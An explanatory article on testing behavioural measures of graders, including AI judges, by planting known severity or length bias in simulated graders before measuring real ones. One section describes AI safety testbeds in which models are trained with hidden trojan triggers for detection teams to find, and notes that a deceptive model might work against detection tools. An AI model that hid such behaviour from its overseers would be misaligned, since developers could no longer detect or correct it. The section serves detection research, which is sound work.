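# Testing a behavioural measure on simulated graders with known parameters before using it on real ones

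## What does it mean to test a measure on simulated graders first?

A grader is a person or an AI model that scores or compares pieces of work, such as a teacher marking essays or a language model picking the better of two chatbot answers. Researchers call a language model in this role an AI grader or an LLM (large language model) judge. AI developers use AI graders to score the output of other AI systems, largely because human graders are slow and expensive.

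A behavioural measure turns a grader's observed scores or choices into a number describing a habit, such as marking harshly, rewarding length, or favouring whichever answer comes first. Checking that number is difficult because nobody knows, for example, how harsh a real grader truly is. One remedy is to build a simulated grader whose harshness the experimenter has chosen, and to see whether the measure recovers the chosen value before using it on real graders.

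### Accuracy and behaviour

People who check an AI grader usually ask whether its scores match human scores, which is a question about accuracy. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, credits human graders with "gold standard quality" and advises calibrating AI graders against them. A behavioural measure describes in which direction a grader departs from other graders, and by how much. A grader can do reasonably well on accuracy and still differ from other graders by a large amount in a consistent direction.

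Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI graders mark the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Their severity, meaning how low a grader scores the same work compared with a reference, varied widely. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, 0.53, but differed in severity by 149 points.

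Correlation depends on whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so taking 100 points off every essay doesn't change it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found a similar problem with nine language models labelling hate speech. The models differed from human graders in severity and in how they used the rating scale, and the paper argues that standard evaluation would largely hide these differences.

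Whether a grader's consistent bias does harm depends on how the scores are used. In Sunkavalli's data, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. If the aim is only to compare two groups of answers, a constant shift cancels out, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes, but a shift that affects one group more than the other does not.

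Checking a grader's consistency can't replace a behavioural measure either, because a grader that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI graders and found two, both in commercial use, that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again (test–retest reliability above 0.95). Both still showed severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

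### Why a real grader has no answer key

Researchers have no known value of a real grader's severity to check a measure against. They see only scores, and each score depends on both the quality of the work and the grader's severity. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) describes this problem in practical exams for medical students. If one site has strong students and strict examiners, and another has weaker students and lenient examiners, the average marks at the two sites could be much the same, so the averages alone would not show that the sites differ.

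Human scores are an imperfect answer key because people disagree with one another. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three AI graders agreed with one human annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on only 80% to 90%. The two annotators labelled different samples, so some of the gap may come from the claims themselves, but some of it seems to reflect different standards. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, which the paper attributes to the model applying a stricter rule about overstatement.

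Sometimes the human reference is even less reliable. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three AI graders score legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the people hardly agreed (a coefficient of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI graders agreed more with each other (0.41), but each correlated only weakly with the average human score. It is hard to tell from these figures which group was wrong, or by how much.

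Human scores are still useful as a reference. Sunkavalli uses them to fix zero on the severity scale, without assuming that they are free of error. When Sunkavalli replaced the human reference with the average of the AI graders, the order of the graders and the 219-point spread remained. Only statements such as "stricter than the human standard" depend on the human scores. But using those scores to validate the measure as well would be circular, because the measure already takes them as an input, and any fault in them passes straight into the result.

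### A grader that takes 2 points off

Suppose an experimenter writes a short program that marks answers out of 20. For each answer the program starts from the true quality, which the experimenter has made up, takes 2 points off, and adds a small random error:

score = true quality − 2 + noise

This program is a simulated grader, which is a grader built to have a chosen tendency. A parameter is a number that determines how the grader behaves. Here the parameter is severity, and the 2 is called the planted parameter because the experimenter set it and therefore knows it. Noise is the part of each score that varies by chance. A simulated grader can also be a language model prompted or trained to behave in a certain way, but a formula is enough for now.

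The measure under test is the average true quality minus the average score, and it should return 2. The table below shows five answers and includes a second simulated grader with the same random errors but a planted severity of zero.

| Answer | True quality | Noise | Score with 2 planted | Score with 0 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +1 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 15 | −2 | 11 | 13 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
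| D | 17 | +1 | 16 | 18 |
| E | 14 | −1 | 11 | 13 |
| Average | 13.4 | −0.2 | 11.2 | 13.2 |

For the first grader, the measure returns an estimate of 13.4 − 11.2 = 2.2. The estimate differs from the true value by 0.2 because the five random errors did not quite cancel. If the errors are independent, a hundred times as many answers would cut the typical gap between the estimate and the true value to a tenth.

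Systematic error does not shrink in this way. Suppose the researcher mistakenly compares the grader's scores with the quality of a different batch of answers, which happens to be a point better on average. The measure will settle near 3, and using 50,000 answers will only make that result more stable. With a real grader, this would look like a precise finding, but with the simulated one the researcher knows the result should have been 2.

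A recovery test compares what a measure returns with the planted values. Correlation fails this test as a measure of severity. The scores in both columns correlate with true quality at 0.91, so the correlation does not reflect the planted 2 points of severity.

The second grader in the table is a null grader, one whose planted value is zero. It shows whether a measure reports an effect that is not there. The original measure returns 0.2 for it, which is reasonably close to zero for only five answers. A rival measure ignores the sign of each gap and averages the sizes. Both measures return 2.2 for the harsh grader, which has 2 points planted, so they would look equally good if tested on that grader alone. But the rival returns 1.0 for the null grader, because it counts random error as harshness.

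Null cases have also exposed problems in serious methods. Yeates and McCray simulated medical exams in which examiners had planted levels of strictness plus random error, then used a standard statistical model to estimate the strictness and adjust the students' marks. They ran each condition 1,000 times. When they planted a difference between sites worth 20% of the scale, the adjustment removed up to 71% of the error in the marks. When they planted no difference, the adjustment treated random error as differences in strictness, and in some conditions the adjusted marks had up to 42% more error than the raw marks. They call this increase "surprising and unexpected".

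*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a milder version for AI graders. Its simulator includes an unbiased grader, with both bias values set to zero. On that grader, a method that allows for bias did somewhat worse than one that ignores it.

Measures in actual use are often more elaborate than a difference of averages, but severity enters them in much the same way. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, which for a five-point scale has the form

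log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the log of the odds that a grader gives the higher of two neighbouring scores. On the right, θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the severity of the grader, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of the step from score c to the next one up. A stricter grader has a larger ρ, which lowers the odds of the higher score. To test the model, an experimenter would choose ρ, generate scores from the formula, fit the model to those scores, and check whether the estimated ρ matches the chosen one.

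### The order of work

The experimenter sets a simulated grader's parameter to a known value, generates scores from that grader, and runs the measure on those scores to estimate the parameter. The experimenter uses the measure on real graders only if its estimate is close to the known value.

The measure must have no information in the simulation that it would lack in real use, a condition that is easy to break. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) lists failure to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator as a common pitfall. The 2-point case above breaks this condition because it gives the measure the true quality of every answer. A fairer version would also simulate a reference grader, including its errors, and give the measure only the reference grader's scores.

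*BayesJudge* (2026) tests a statistical model of human and AI graders on simulated data first, then on real data. The simulated dataset has 1,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, with two simulated people (an expert and a novice) and two simulated AI graders (one unbiased and one with position bias). Every pair appears in both orders. The researchers set all the error rates and biases in advance, so they could check the model's estimates against them. The real data, scores of text summaries, had no preset values to check against, so the researchers instead measured how well the model predicted what human graders did.

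### Where the practice comes from

Educational testing has used this approach for about half a century. In *Evaluation With Artificial Data of a Procedure for Estimating Ability* (1975), Lord ran the test-scoring program LOGIST on artificial data to see how accurately it estimated different parameters. The term "recovery" was in use by 1982, when *Recovery of two- and three-parameter logistic item characteristic curves* simulated between 200 and 2,000 examinees at a time.

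Those studies concerned test-takers and questions, but others applied the method to human graders. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* (Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer, 2001) compared ways of assigning graders to examinees. Having every grader mark everything worked best, but it is rarely practical. When separate groups of graders marked separate groups of examinees, the ability estimates were biased for examinees assigned to the most extreme graders. *The Effects of Rater Severity and Rater Distribution on Examinees' Ability Estimation* (Wang and Yao, 2013) compared two models of grader severity, partly on how well each recovered the graders' parameters.

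Psychologists and neuroscientists who fit mathematical models to people's choices have the same problem, since they can't observe a participant's learning rate directly. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call parameter recovery a crucial part of any model-based analysis. They recommend simulating data with known parameter values, fitting the model to those data, and comparing the estimates with the known values. A weak correlation between the two, or a consistent bias, means either that the experiment has too little data or that the code has a bug, which in their experience is "fairly likely". They tested this on a simulated learner choosing between two slot machines, repeating the process 1,000 times with new parameter values. The estimates matched the known values fairly well overall, but less well when the parameter controlling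 how randomly the learner chose was very small or very large.

Wilson and Collins also advise humility about a successful recovery test, because the same model both generates and analyses the data. They doubt that this ever happens with a real mind.

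## Why should success on simulated graders count as evidence about real ones?

A recovery test produces a fact about simulated graders. Anyone who then uses the measure on a real grader relies on an argument with two premises:

- Premise 1 (recovery): for every planted value in a stated range, the measure returns that value to within a stated error.
- Premise 2 (match): in the respects that affect the measure, the real grader's scores arise in the same way as the simulated grader's scores.
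- Conclusion: the number that the measure returns for the real grader is right to within the same error.

If a researcher gives simulated graders severities between 0 and 4 marks on a 20-mark scale, the measure might estimate each severity to within half a mark in nearly every run. If it then returns 2.2 for a real teacher who grades like the simulated graders, the teacher's severity is almost certainly between 1.7 and 2.7. But the teacher may be harsh only on long answers, while the simulated graders were equally harsh on everything. In that case, the estimate depends on how many long answers were in the pile, and would change if that number changed.

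The recovery test supports only the recovery premise. Running it another 10,000 times would estimate the half-mark error more precisely but provide no evidence about the teacher. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents software for fitting statistical models, uses the word "verification" for such checks, which come before researchers apply a model to real data "where those assumptions may not hold". *Simulation Studies in Psychometrics* (2025), a teaching module on educational testing, warns that simulated findings may apply in practice only to the extent that the simulated data resemble real data. It adds that findings from real data also have limits, which depend on how researchers collected the data. So a researcher who skips simulation and studies 50 real teachers still needs some kind of match premise to draw any conclusion about a 51st.

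Chemists rely on the same argument when they measure pesticide in food. They have to extract the pesticide first, and some stays behind. To estimate the loss, they add a known amount of pesticide, called a spike, and measure how much comes out. Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, accept this method only if the added pesticide behaves like the pesticide already in the food. Often it doesn't, because the original pesticide may have bonded chemically with the food, so the spike comes out more easily.

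Suppose, for example, that the laboratory recovers 90% of the spike but only 60% of the original pesticide. A sample containing 100 units gives a reading of 60, which the chemist corrects to 60 ÷ 0.9, or about 67. The result is a third too low, and repeating the spike experiment wouldn't reveal the error, because it would give 90% every time.

A spike also checks only the steps that come after it, as Burns et al. (2002) point out. Simulated graders built from a formula have a similar limitation. A program that takes 2 points off each answer starts from a quality score the experimenter has already set, so the test leaves out the step in which a real grader reads the answer and forms an opinion of it.

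### Failure counts for more than success

A measure is easiest to test on a simulated grader that follows the measure's own assumptions. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls even a successful recovery a "best-case scenario". A measure that can't recover the value set in the simulation is unlikely to work on real graders, who depart from its assumptions in ways the researcher doesn't control. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to statistical modelling, says that good results on simulated data don't guarantee good results on real data, but that there is no point in hoping a method that fails on simulated data will work on real data.

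Failing on simulated graders is stronger evidence than passing, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 out of 100 measures would work on real graders. Of the other 50, 20 have a fault that shows up in simulation, such as a coding error, and 30 would go wrong only because real graders differ from simulated ones. If all the good measures pass the recovery test, 80 measures pass, and 50 of them work. A pass therefore raises the chance that a measure works from 50% to about 63%, while a failure lowers it to zero.

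So success is evidence, though fairly modest in this example. Its strength depends on how many bad measures have faults that the simulation can reveal. If 45 of the 50 bad measures did, a pass would raise the chance that a measure is good to 91%. The recovery test can't be used to find how many do, because that depends on how closely real graders resemble the simulated ones.

A single failure on simulated data can be enough to discredit a method. In a comment on the blog post *Simulated-data experimentation* (2021), a reader recalled a paper, probably from the 1970s, whose model reproduced a peak of extinctions about 50 million years ago when its developers fed in the known data. A critic then fed in random numbers, and the model produced the same peak. The reader was writing from memory and warned that some details would be wrong, but the random numbers served the same purpose as a null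 grader. Because the model produced an effect from data that contained none, its success on the real data was not evidence that it worked.

A failure may be irrelevant, however, if the simulation is unrealistic in the respect that caused it. Suppose an experimenter gives a simulated grader a typical random error of 5 marks and has it score 20 answers. The estimate of severity will typically miss by about 1.1 marks (5 divided by the square root of 20), which is poor if the planted value is 2. But if the real grader's random error is only 1 mark, the typical miss will be about 0.2, and the failure is weak evidence of how the measure will do in practice.

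*Experiment in Physics* (1998), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dispute of this kind over gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported detecting the waves, but six other experiments found none. Weber's critics put acoustic pulses of known energy into their own detectors. Their method of analysis detected the pulses, but Weber's did not, whether he or the critics applied it.

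According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Weber had a reply to this apparent failure on planted signals. He argued that real gravitational pulses were longer than expected and that his method was better at finding long ones. If he had been right, missing the planted pulses would not have mattered much. To check this, the critics ran his method on their own data, searched specifically for long pulses, and still found nothing.

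Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, draws a more sceptical lesson from the episode. He argues that a stand-in signal can't give independent grounds for trusting an apparatus, because scientists must already have decided that the stand-in is a good one. The encyclopedia entry, by contrast, treats the physicists' verdict as a reasoned one. According to its notes, the stand-in is clearly adequate in most physics experiments, and where it is questionable, physicists put considerable effort into establishing that it is adequate. It seems fair to ask the same of people who measure graders, so a researcher who wants to dismiss a failed recovery test should name what is unrealistic about the simulated graders, change it, and run the test again.

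### Is the test circular?

An obvious objection is that the experimenter generates scores from an equation and then analyses them with the same equation, so the analysis should be expected to recover the planted value. The textbook chapter *Simulations as evidence* summarises this worry as "simulations are doomed to succeed".

Researchers in physics and medical imaging often solve inverse problems, which means working back from measurements to whatever produced them. The mathematicians Colton and Kress call it an "inverse crime" to use the same model to generate test data and to work back from them. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, quotes their advice that the program generating the data should have "no connection" to the program analysing them, and then disputes it.

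Success is less certain than the objection assumes, because recovering a grader's severity from scores is a different task from generating the scores. A simulation can take 2 points off each answer with one line of code, but estimating severity from the scores of many graders, each of whom marked different work, may need a long program with many places for mistakes. If that program has a plus sign where a minus should be, it will estimate a simulated severity of 2 as −2. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) offers a general procedure for catching coding errors and inaccurate computation, and states that the procedure works within the scope of a given model.

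*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a technique that maps electrical conductivity inside the body, treats the same-model test as a natural first step whose failure helps to diagnose problems in the program. This only works if separate code generates and analyses the scores. If one faulty function does both, the fault can cancel itself out.

Even if the code and the equation are correct, there may be too little data to estimate the graders' parameters. Testing on simulated graders shows this before anyone pays for real grading.

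Several values can also fit the data equally well, even when the equation is right. In Wirgin's example, a physicist tries to locate a flat mirror from how it reflects a wave of one frequency. Exactly the same equation generates the data and analyses them, which is called an "inverse crime". Yet the analysis returns the true position along with infinitely many false ones, spaced at regular intervals. A second measurement at another frequency can rule out the false ones.

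Graders present a similar problem, since strong work under a strict grader can get the same score as weaker work under a lenient one. A recovery test that withholds the work's true quality will reveal this problem.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. If the simulation generates scores with the same equation the measure assumes, the test can't reveal that the equation is wrong, which is the fault most likely to matter with real graders. A harder test generates the scores by a different process. For a measure that assumes constant severity, the experimenter could simulate graders who become harsher as answers get longer, or who tire after the first hundred answers.

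In conductivity imaging, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends generating test data with a model independent of the one used in the analysis, or at least dividing the simulated body into a much finer grid. Choosing how the two models should differ is difficult. Simply Statistics' *The importance of simulating the extremes* (2013) observes that anyone can simulate from their own model, but finding reasonable ways for it to fail takes creativity, and recommends "playing the evil demon" with one's own methods.

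Changing the process that generates the simulated data makes the test harder only if the change affects something the measure depends on. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes an AI method for inverse problems, such as working out an object's structure from the waves it scatters. The researchers trained it on data from one numerical approximation of the physics and tested it on data from two less accurate ones. The scattering data differed by up to 10%, but the adjoints, which are quantities computed from those data, hardly changed. Similarly, simulating graders with an unusual pattern of random errors is a weak test of a measure that averages those errors away.

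Wirgin argues against insisting on a different process, because the mismatch makes the answers wrong. In one of Wirgin's examples, the data come from a curve and the analysis assumes a straight line. If p is the planted value, the analysis returns

estimate = p + c × p²

where c says how strongly the curve bends. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants to recover the value very accurately should not follow Colton and Kress. This is true, but a researcher about to measure real graders has little use for an accurate recovery that depends on a perfect match. The error c × p² is more useful, because it gives an idea of how far off the measure could be if real graders follow a curve of that kind. Wirgin also notes that nobody can commit the inverse crime with real data, since nobody knows the process that generated them.

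### The range of planted values

Wirgin's formula also shows why the recovery premise has to state a range. Suppose c is 0.05. The measure then returns 0.51 for a planted value of 0.5 and 1.05 for a planted value of 1, so a researcher who tests values from 0 to 1 and tolerates errors of 0.1 will conclude that the measure works. If the formula still holds at higher values, the measure returns 3.45 for a grader whose true value is 3. That error is nine times as large as the error at 1, and the researcher would not have seen it because the test included no values above 1.

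Rating scales cause a more common problem because they have a lowest score. Suppose a simulated grader with no random error scores four answers worth 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It subtracts its severity from each answer's quality but can't give a score below 1. The measure is the average quality, 3.5, minus the average score.

| Planted severity | Scores given | Average score | Severity returned |
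|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The measure recovers severities of 0 and 1 exactly. At a severity of 3 it is off by three quarters of a point, and above 4 it doesn't distinguish one severity from another.

*Ten simple rules* advises researchers who have already analysed their real data to plant values like the ones they obtained. It says that those using a published model can take the range from earlier studies, and those with an entirely new model should simulate as wide a range as possible. For example, a researcher who gets 2.25 from a real grader and then plants 2 and 3 will find, as in the table, that the measure reads too low in that range.

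But matching the range of simulated severities to the estimates from real graders works less well when those estimates hit a ceiling. This measure can never return more than 2.5, so the simulated range would stop at 2.5 even if a real grader's severity were 5. Simulating severities well beyond the largest estimate is safer.

Failure outside the range of real graders may be harmless. If there is good reason to think that every real grader's parameter is between 0 and 1, it doesn't matter that the measure fails at 3.

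Thompson and colleagues face the same issue with spikes. At very low concentrations, nearly all of an added substance may stick to the food or the glassware, so recovery is close to zero, while at high concentrations recovery may be almost complete. They recommend testing a range of concentrations or, where that is too expensive, a level where the answer matters, such as a legal limit. For a grader, that could be the severity at which a typical student would drop below the pass mark.

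The number of answers, their quality and the amount of random error can all fall outside the tested range, just as the planted value can. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* criticises conference papers that show a method doing very well on single circular objects but show nothing more complicated. It also warns against "tweaking", or adjusting a program's settings by trial and error until the known answers come out right. A tweaked program will probably do well on cases close to the ones used for tweaking, and the review recommends blind trials to remove the temptation. Simulating many combinations of conditions also helps, but *Simulations as evidence* concedes that a critic can always suspect whatever the experimenter held fixed.

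### Planted behaviours in AI safety

AI safety researchers use a similar argument for a harder problem, which is finding out whether their tools could detect an AI model that deceives its developers. They have no known answers to check the tools against, because a successful deceiver looks honest. Some researchers therefore propose "testbeds", which are similar problems where the results are much easier to check. The idea comes from engineering, where aerospace companies test rocket parts in pressure chambers and on vibration rigs before launch.

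In one kind of testbed, a team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as a trojan, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A second team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often the second team's tools succeed. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

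The argument is that the tools find planted behaviours at a certain rate, and behaviours that arise by accident in training leave the same kind of traces, so the tools would find accidental behaviours at about the same rate. As with graders, the experiment supports the first premise, but the second is an assumption about transfer that needs a separate argument.

That assumption can fail without anyone noticing. One method did well on TrojAI, a benchmark for detecting trojans, by searching for simple triggers, which worked because most of the benchmark's triggers were simple. An accidental behaviour may not have a simple trigger. A planted behaviour may also resemble the chemist's spike, which is added late and is easier to extract than what was already there. And a model that really was deceptive might work against the tools, a difficulty that people measuring severity don't usually face.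 Designers of testbeds can reduce the first risk by varying everything about the planted behaviours except the feature they care about, so that a tool can't succeed by exploiting an accident of the design.

Other testbeds use easier tasks to stand in for ones too difficult for any human to check. Developers may one day need to control how AI systems behave on such difficult tasks, and by definition they can't test that directly, but they can test a smaller jump in difficulty. For example, they can train a model to follow instructions whose results a ten-year-old could evaluate, then see whether it still follows instructions whose results only someone with a doctorate could evaluate. Success is encouraging if this jump resembles the one from expert to beyond human ability. It is hard to tell whether it does, but trying many kinds of jump would at least show whether success depends on this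 one.

Under one proposal, regulators would require a company to show that its tools can find trojans planted in a testbed before it deploys a model. If the tools missed some, the regulator would have good reason to refuse release, unless the trojans were unrealistic. Finding them all would again count for less, because the regulator would still have to judge whether a real problem would look like the planted ones.

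## How is a recovery test run?

Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI grader, which marks answers from 0 to 10, gives extra marks for length. The plan is to have it grade 200 answers twice, once as written and once padded with 100 words that add nothing of value, and to average the 200 differences. Before paying for any of this, the researcher can try the measure on simulated graders that follow the formula

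score = quality + λ × length + noise

Length is in units of 100 words, and λ (lambda) is the planted parameter. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mark, so about two thirds of scores fall within 1 mark of their noise-free values.

### Defining the parameter and choosing its range

λ is the number of marks the grader adds for every 100 extra words when the quality of the answer stays the same. The condition about quality is easy to leave out, but without it λ is a different quantity, because if longer answers also tend to be better, they will score higher even under a grader that ignores length. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal and found that 13 of the 64 that set out to estimate some quantity never stated what it was.

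The researcher then picks values to plant, say −0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 mark per 100 words. A full mark per 100 words would be a very strong habit on a ten-point scale. The negative value allows for graders that prefer short answers, and also catches a program that subtracts the two scores in the wrong order. The smallest effect the researcher cares about is 0.2, because 500 words of padding would then earn an answer an extra mark.

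The null graders are those with λ = 0. Everything else in the simulation should be as messy as in the real study. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated 2,046 situations in which the groups of answers being compared were equally good, but the simulated AI grader could still favour one group or make random errors. Ordinary significance tests on its raw scores reported a difference 15% to 17% of the time, depending on the test, when the intended rate was 5%. After a correction that used a small sample of human scores, the average rate was between 4.4% and 5.3%. The uncorrected tests would have looked fine if the simulated grader had had none of these faults.

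Other settings, such as the amount of noise or the number of answers, may also affect the result. Morris and colleagues prefer testing every combination of settings to changing one at a time, because two settings can worsen the result together even when neither does alone. When there are too many combinations, they suggest changing each setting separately, predicting the result when two of them are extreme, and running that case to check the prediction.

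### Writing the simulator

For each of the 200 answers, the simulator draws a quality from a distribution with, say, a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. It produces one score by adding noise to the quality, and a second by adding λ and fresh noise to the same quality. The measure uses only the scores. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* advises giving the simulation the same settings as the real experiment, and analysing the simulated data with the same code if possible. Here, that means 200 pairs of scores, limited to the range 0 to 10, and whole marks if the real grader gives whole marks. The researcher can estimate the noise by having the real grader score a few answers many times.

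Rounding to whole marks makes little difference here, because the noise is large enough for the rounding errors to average out. But if a grader had no noise and every answer's quality was a whole number, rounding could hide the effect completely. With λ = 0.2, an answer worth 5 would score 5.2 when padded, which rounds to 5. The measure would then return 0 however many answers the grader marked.

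Morris and colleagues recommend starting with a single very large dataset to check that the simulator works correctly. With 100,000 pairs, the mean difference should be within about 0.01 of the planted value. They also describe a mistake that "several good programmers" have made, which is to confuse the variance with the standard deviation. The usual notation for a normal distribution gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation), but some software takes the standard deviation. The length example would hide this mistake, because its standard deviation is 1 and the square of 1 is 1. The researcher should therefore run the simulator at least once with a different amount of noise.

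### How many pairs and how many repeats

Subtracting the short version's score from the padded version's score removes quality, which is the same in both:

difference = λ + (noise in padded score − noise in short score)

The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to 2, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Averaging 200 differences divides this by √200, which gives a standard error of 0.1. This is the typical gap between the estimate and the true value due to chance.

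Researchers usually report an effect as detected when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, a rule that wrongly flags 5% of null graders. The measure detects a planted λ of 0.5, which is five standard errors from zero, nearly every time, but it detects a planted λ of 0.2, which is only two standard errors from zero, about 52% of the time. This detection rate is called the power. With 800 pairs, the standard error halves to 0.05 and the power at λ = 0.2 rises to about 98%.

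These figures assume that the noise contains no stray values. Suppose 5% of the AI grader's replies are unreadable and the researcher's software records them as zeros. If this happens equally often for short and padded answers, the average estimate shrinks by only 5%, but the standard error rises to 0.15 and the power at λ = 0.2 falls to about 25%. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, found a similar problem when they replaced up to 25% of simulated people's choices with random ones. Even a small share of random choices badly impaired standard parameter estimation, and 5% could be enough to reduce the power to detect differences between conditions.

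More pairs make the estimate of λ more precise, while more repeats of the whole simulated study make it clearer how well the measure performs. A single run is weak evidence because, as *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* points out, correct code can miss one planted value by bad luck while faulty code appears to recover it. In the length example, an unlucky batch might give an estimate of 0.72 when λ is 0.5. The correct 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.52 to 0.92 and misses 0.5. A program that mistakenly made the standard error ten times too large would report an interval from −1.24 to 2.68, which contains 0.5 but is too wide to be much use.

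When a rate p, such as the share of null graders flagged, is estimated from R repeats, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). For a rate of 95%, that is about 3 percentage points with 50 repeats, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. Of the 100 studies reviewed by Morris and colleagues, 87 gave the number of repeats, but only four of those justified it, and 93 of the 100 didn't mention this kind of error.

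The number of repeats matters most when someone picks out the worst result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* used 200 repeats in each of 2,046 situations, with an intended false-positive rate of 5%. The highest rate in any single situation was between 10% and 12.5%, depending on the test. With that many repeats and situations, chance alone would push the highest rate to about 11% even if the true rate were 5% everywhere.

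### Fixing the pass mark

The researcher writes down what counts as a pass before looking at any results, because it's tempting to decide afterwards that any result was good enough. For the length measure, the rule might be that the average estimate is within 0.05 of every planted value, 93% to 97% of the 95% intervals contain the planted value, the measure flags no more than 7% of null graders, and it detects λ = 0.2 at least 80% of the time. With 1,000 repeats, the limits of 93%, 97% and 7% are almost three standard errors from the expected rates of 95% and 5%, which allows for chance variation.

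The 200-pair plan fails this test because its power at λ = 0.2 is only 52%. The researcher could grade 400 pairs, which gives about 81% power, or keep 200 and say in advance that the study can't reliably detect effects much smaller than 0.3. Either is better than finding no effect in a real grader and reporting that it ignores length.

How accurate a measure must be to pass depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. It must recover the size of λ correctly to support a claim that a grader adds half a mark per 100 words, but it only has to put graders in the right order to support a claim that one favours length more than another. If a measure fails and the researcher repairs it, the next test should use fresh random numbers, in case the repair works only on the old ones.

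### Two designs that fail

Padding answers takes work, so the researcher may be tempted to use 400 existing answers of different lengths, have each graded once, and fit a straight line of score against length. The slope of the line is then the measure. But longer answers are often better, so suppose the simulator makes quality rise by 0.3 marks per 100 words:

score = (base quality + 0.3 × length) + λ × length + noise
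= base quality + (λ + 0.3) × length + noise

The slope is λ + 0.3, so a null grader, with λ = 0, appears to give 0.3 marks per 100 words for length alone. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and base quality has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.07 and the measure flags 99% of null graders. A grader that takes off 0.3 marks per 100 words would look unbiased. Using more answers wouldn't correct this error, because it is systematic.

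The regression fails as a measure of λ, although it could be defended as a correct answer to a different question, how much higher longer answers score. Morris and colleagues warn that two methods can disagree because they answer different questions, without either being faulty. The regression would have passed if the simulator had drawn length and quality independently, so the simulation has to include the link between them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* therefore includes simulated graders influenced by a feature such as length, both where the feature is unrelated to quality and where the two are correlated.

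The second failure affects the paired design. Suppose that 30% of the answers are so good that they get the top mark with or without padding, while the rest stay clear of it. Ignoring noise at the ceiling, the difference is zero for 30% of the pairs and averages λ for the other 70%:

average difference = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × λ = 0.7 × λ

A planted λ of 0.5 therefore comes back as about 0.35. The table shows what each design returns on average over many repeats.

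| Planted λ | Pairs, no ceiling | Separate answers, quality rises with length | Pairs, 30% at the top mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A ceiling is usually visible in the scores. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* reports a simulation in which every test score above 33 was changed to 33, producing a clear spike at 33 in the histogram. The mean came out too low, while the median was less affected. However, using the median would not fix the length measure. With λ = 0.5, about 25% of the differences are negative and 30% are exactly zero, so the median difference is zero and shows no length bias.

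The researcher can also vary the strength of the ceiling. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, used a parameter that controls how strongly scores bunch at the end of the scale, and examined its effect on estimates of group differences, their intervals and several common tests. The researcher could run the length measure with 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of simulated answers at the top mark, and count how many of the real answers get that mark.

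### What to report

Guo, Roelofs and Figner describe correlating the planted values with the fitted ones as the usual last step of a recovery test. In the table above, all three columns correlate perfectly with the planted values, even though two of the designs are bad. Correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line, and in the two bad designs that line is not the one where fitted values equal planted values.

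It is more informative to describe the line itself:

recovered value = intercept + slope × planted value

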